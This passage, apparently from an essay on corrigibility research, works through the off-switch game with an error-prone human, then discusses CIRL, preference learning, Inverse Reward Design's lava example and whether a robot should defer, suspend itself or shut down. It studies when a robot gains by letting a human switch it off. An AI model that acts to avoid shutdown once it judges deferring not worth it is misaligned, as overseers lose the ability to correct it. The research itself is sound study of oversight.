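where π(U) is the probability that she allows a plan worth U. The left side is the value of waiting. If μ is positive, the robot's best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ gives

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − μ(1 − E[π(U)]),

and 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that she presses the switch.

Suppose μ is 4, σ is 12 and she makes the kind of errors the group assumed, with β = 10. She then presses the switch about 42% of the time, and the average slope of π is about 0.019. Waiting gains about 2.74 because she is more likely to allow the plan when its value is higher, and loses about 1.69 because she often stops a plan whose expected value is positive. Δ is therefore about 1.05, compared with 3.05 if she never made a mistake.

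### What the models left out

The older texts raise doubts that these models can't represent. Hibbard worried in 2003 that wealthy organisations would define Friendliness to suit themselves, and Yudkowsky worried in 2004 that the programmers might want the wrong thing. The Berkeley games score outcomes by the human's reward function, so the human can choose the wrong action but can't have the wrong values.

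Soares and colleagues wanted a system that understands it may be flawed, including in the way it learns. "The Off-Switch Game" takes the robot's prior as given and leaves mistaken models to future work. The next year, Milli and colleagues studied robots whose models are missing features. Carey studied errors in the prior.

In 2021 Filan asked Hadfield-Menell what happens once a robot has learned all it can from people. Hadfield-Menell answered that a robot need not reach that point if people's preferences change over time, and that one whose uncertainty had correctly disappeared would not need an off switch. He also thought it was probably a mistake to build systems that end up as fully rational maximisers. This concedes a good deal to the critics, because the theorem is about a robot of that kind.

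The models also leave out reflection. Extrapolated volition concerns what people would want if they knew more, whereas the human in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning knows θ from the start. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that θ could stand for something like the welfare functions of moral philosophy, but that it might then be unreasonable to assume the human observes it. In a later model by Lawrence Chan and others, the human learns what she likes by trying things. Someone who has never had tea or coffee may choose tea the first time, and a robot should not conclude from this that she prefers it. The model allows for people not knowing their own tastes, but not for the possibility that they would reject those tastes if they were wiser.

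Another paper from the Berkeley group, *Inverse Reward Design*, came closer to the question of what the designers should have written. It treats the reward function they wrote as evidence about the one they meant. In an example Hadfield-Menell gave Filan, designers write a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach pots of gold. Somebody later sends the robot to Hawaii, where there is lava. The designers tested the robot where there was no lava, so any reward value they gave lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot should therefore learn nothing about lava from the reward they wrote.

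Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose it thinks crossing lava is equally likely to be worth +20 or −20, and the route across saves 3. The route's expected value is 3, so the robot takes it. If the robot plans for the worst case, the route is worth −17 and it goes round. When Hadfield-Menell tried to build this kind of caution, he found he had to specify what the robot should do when it was too uncertain. Yudkowsky had already specified this for his young AI in 2004: it should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.
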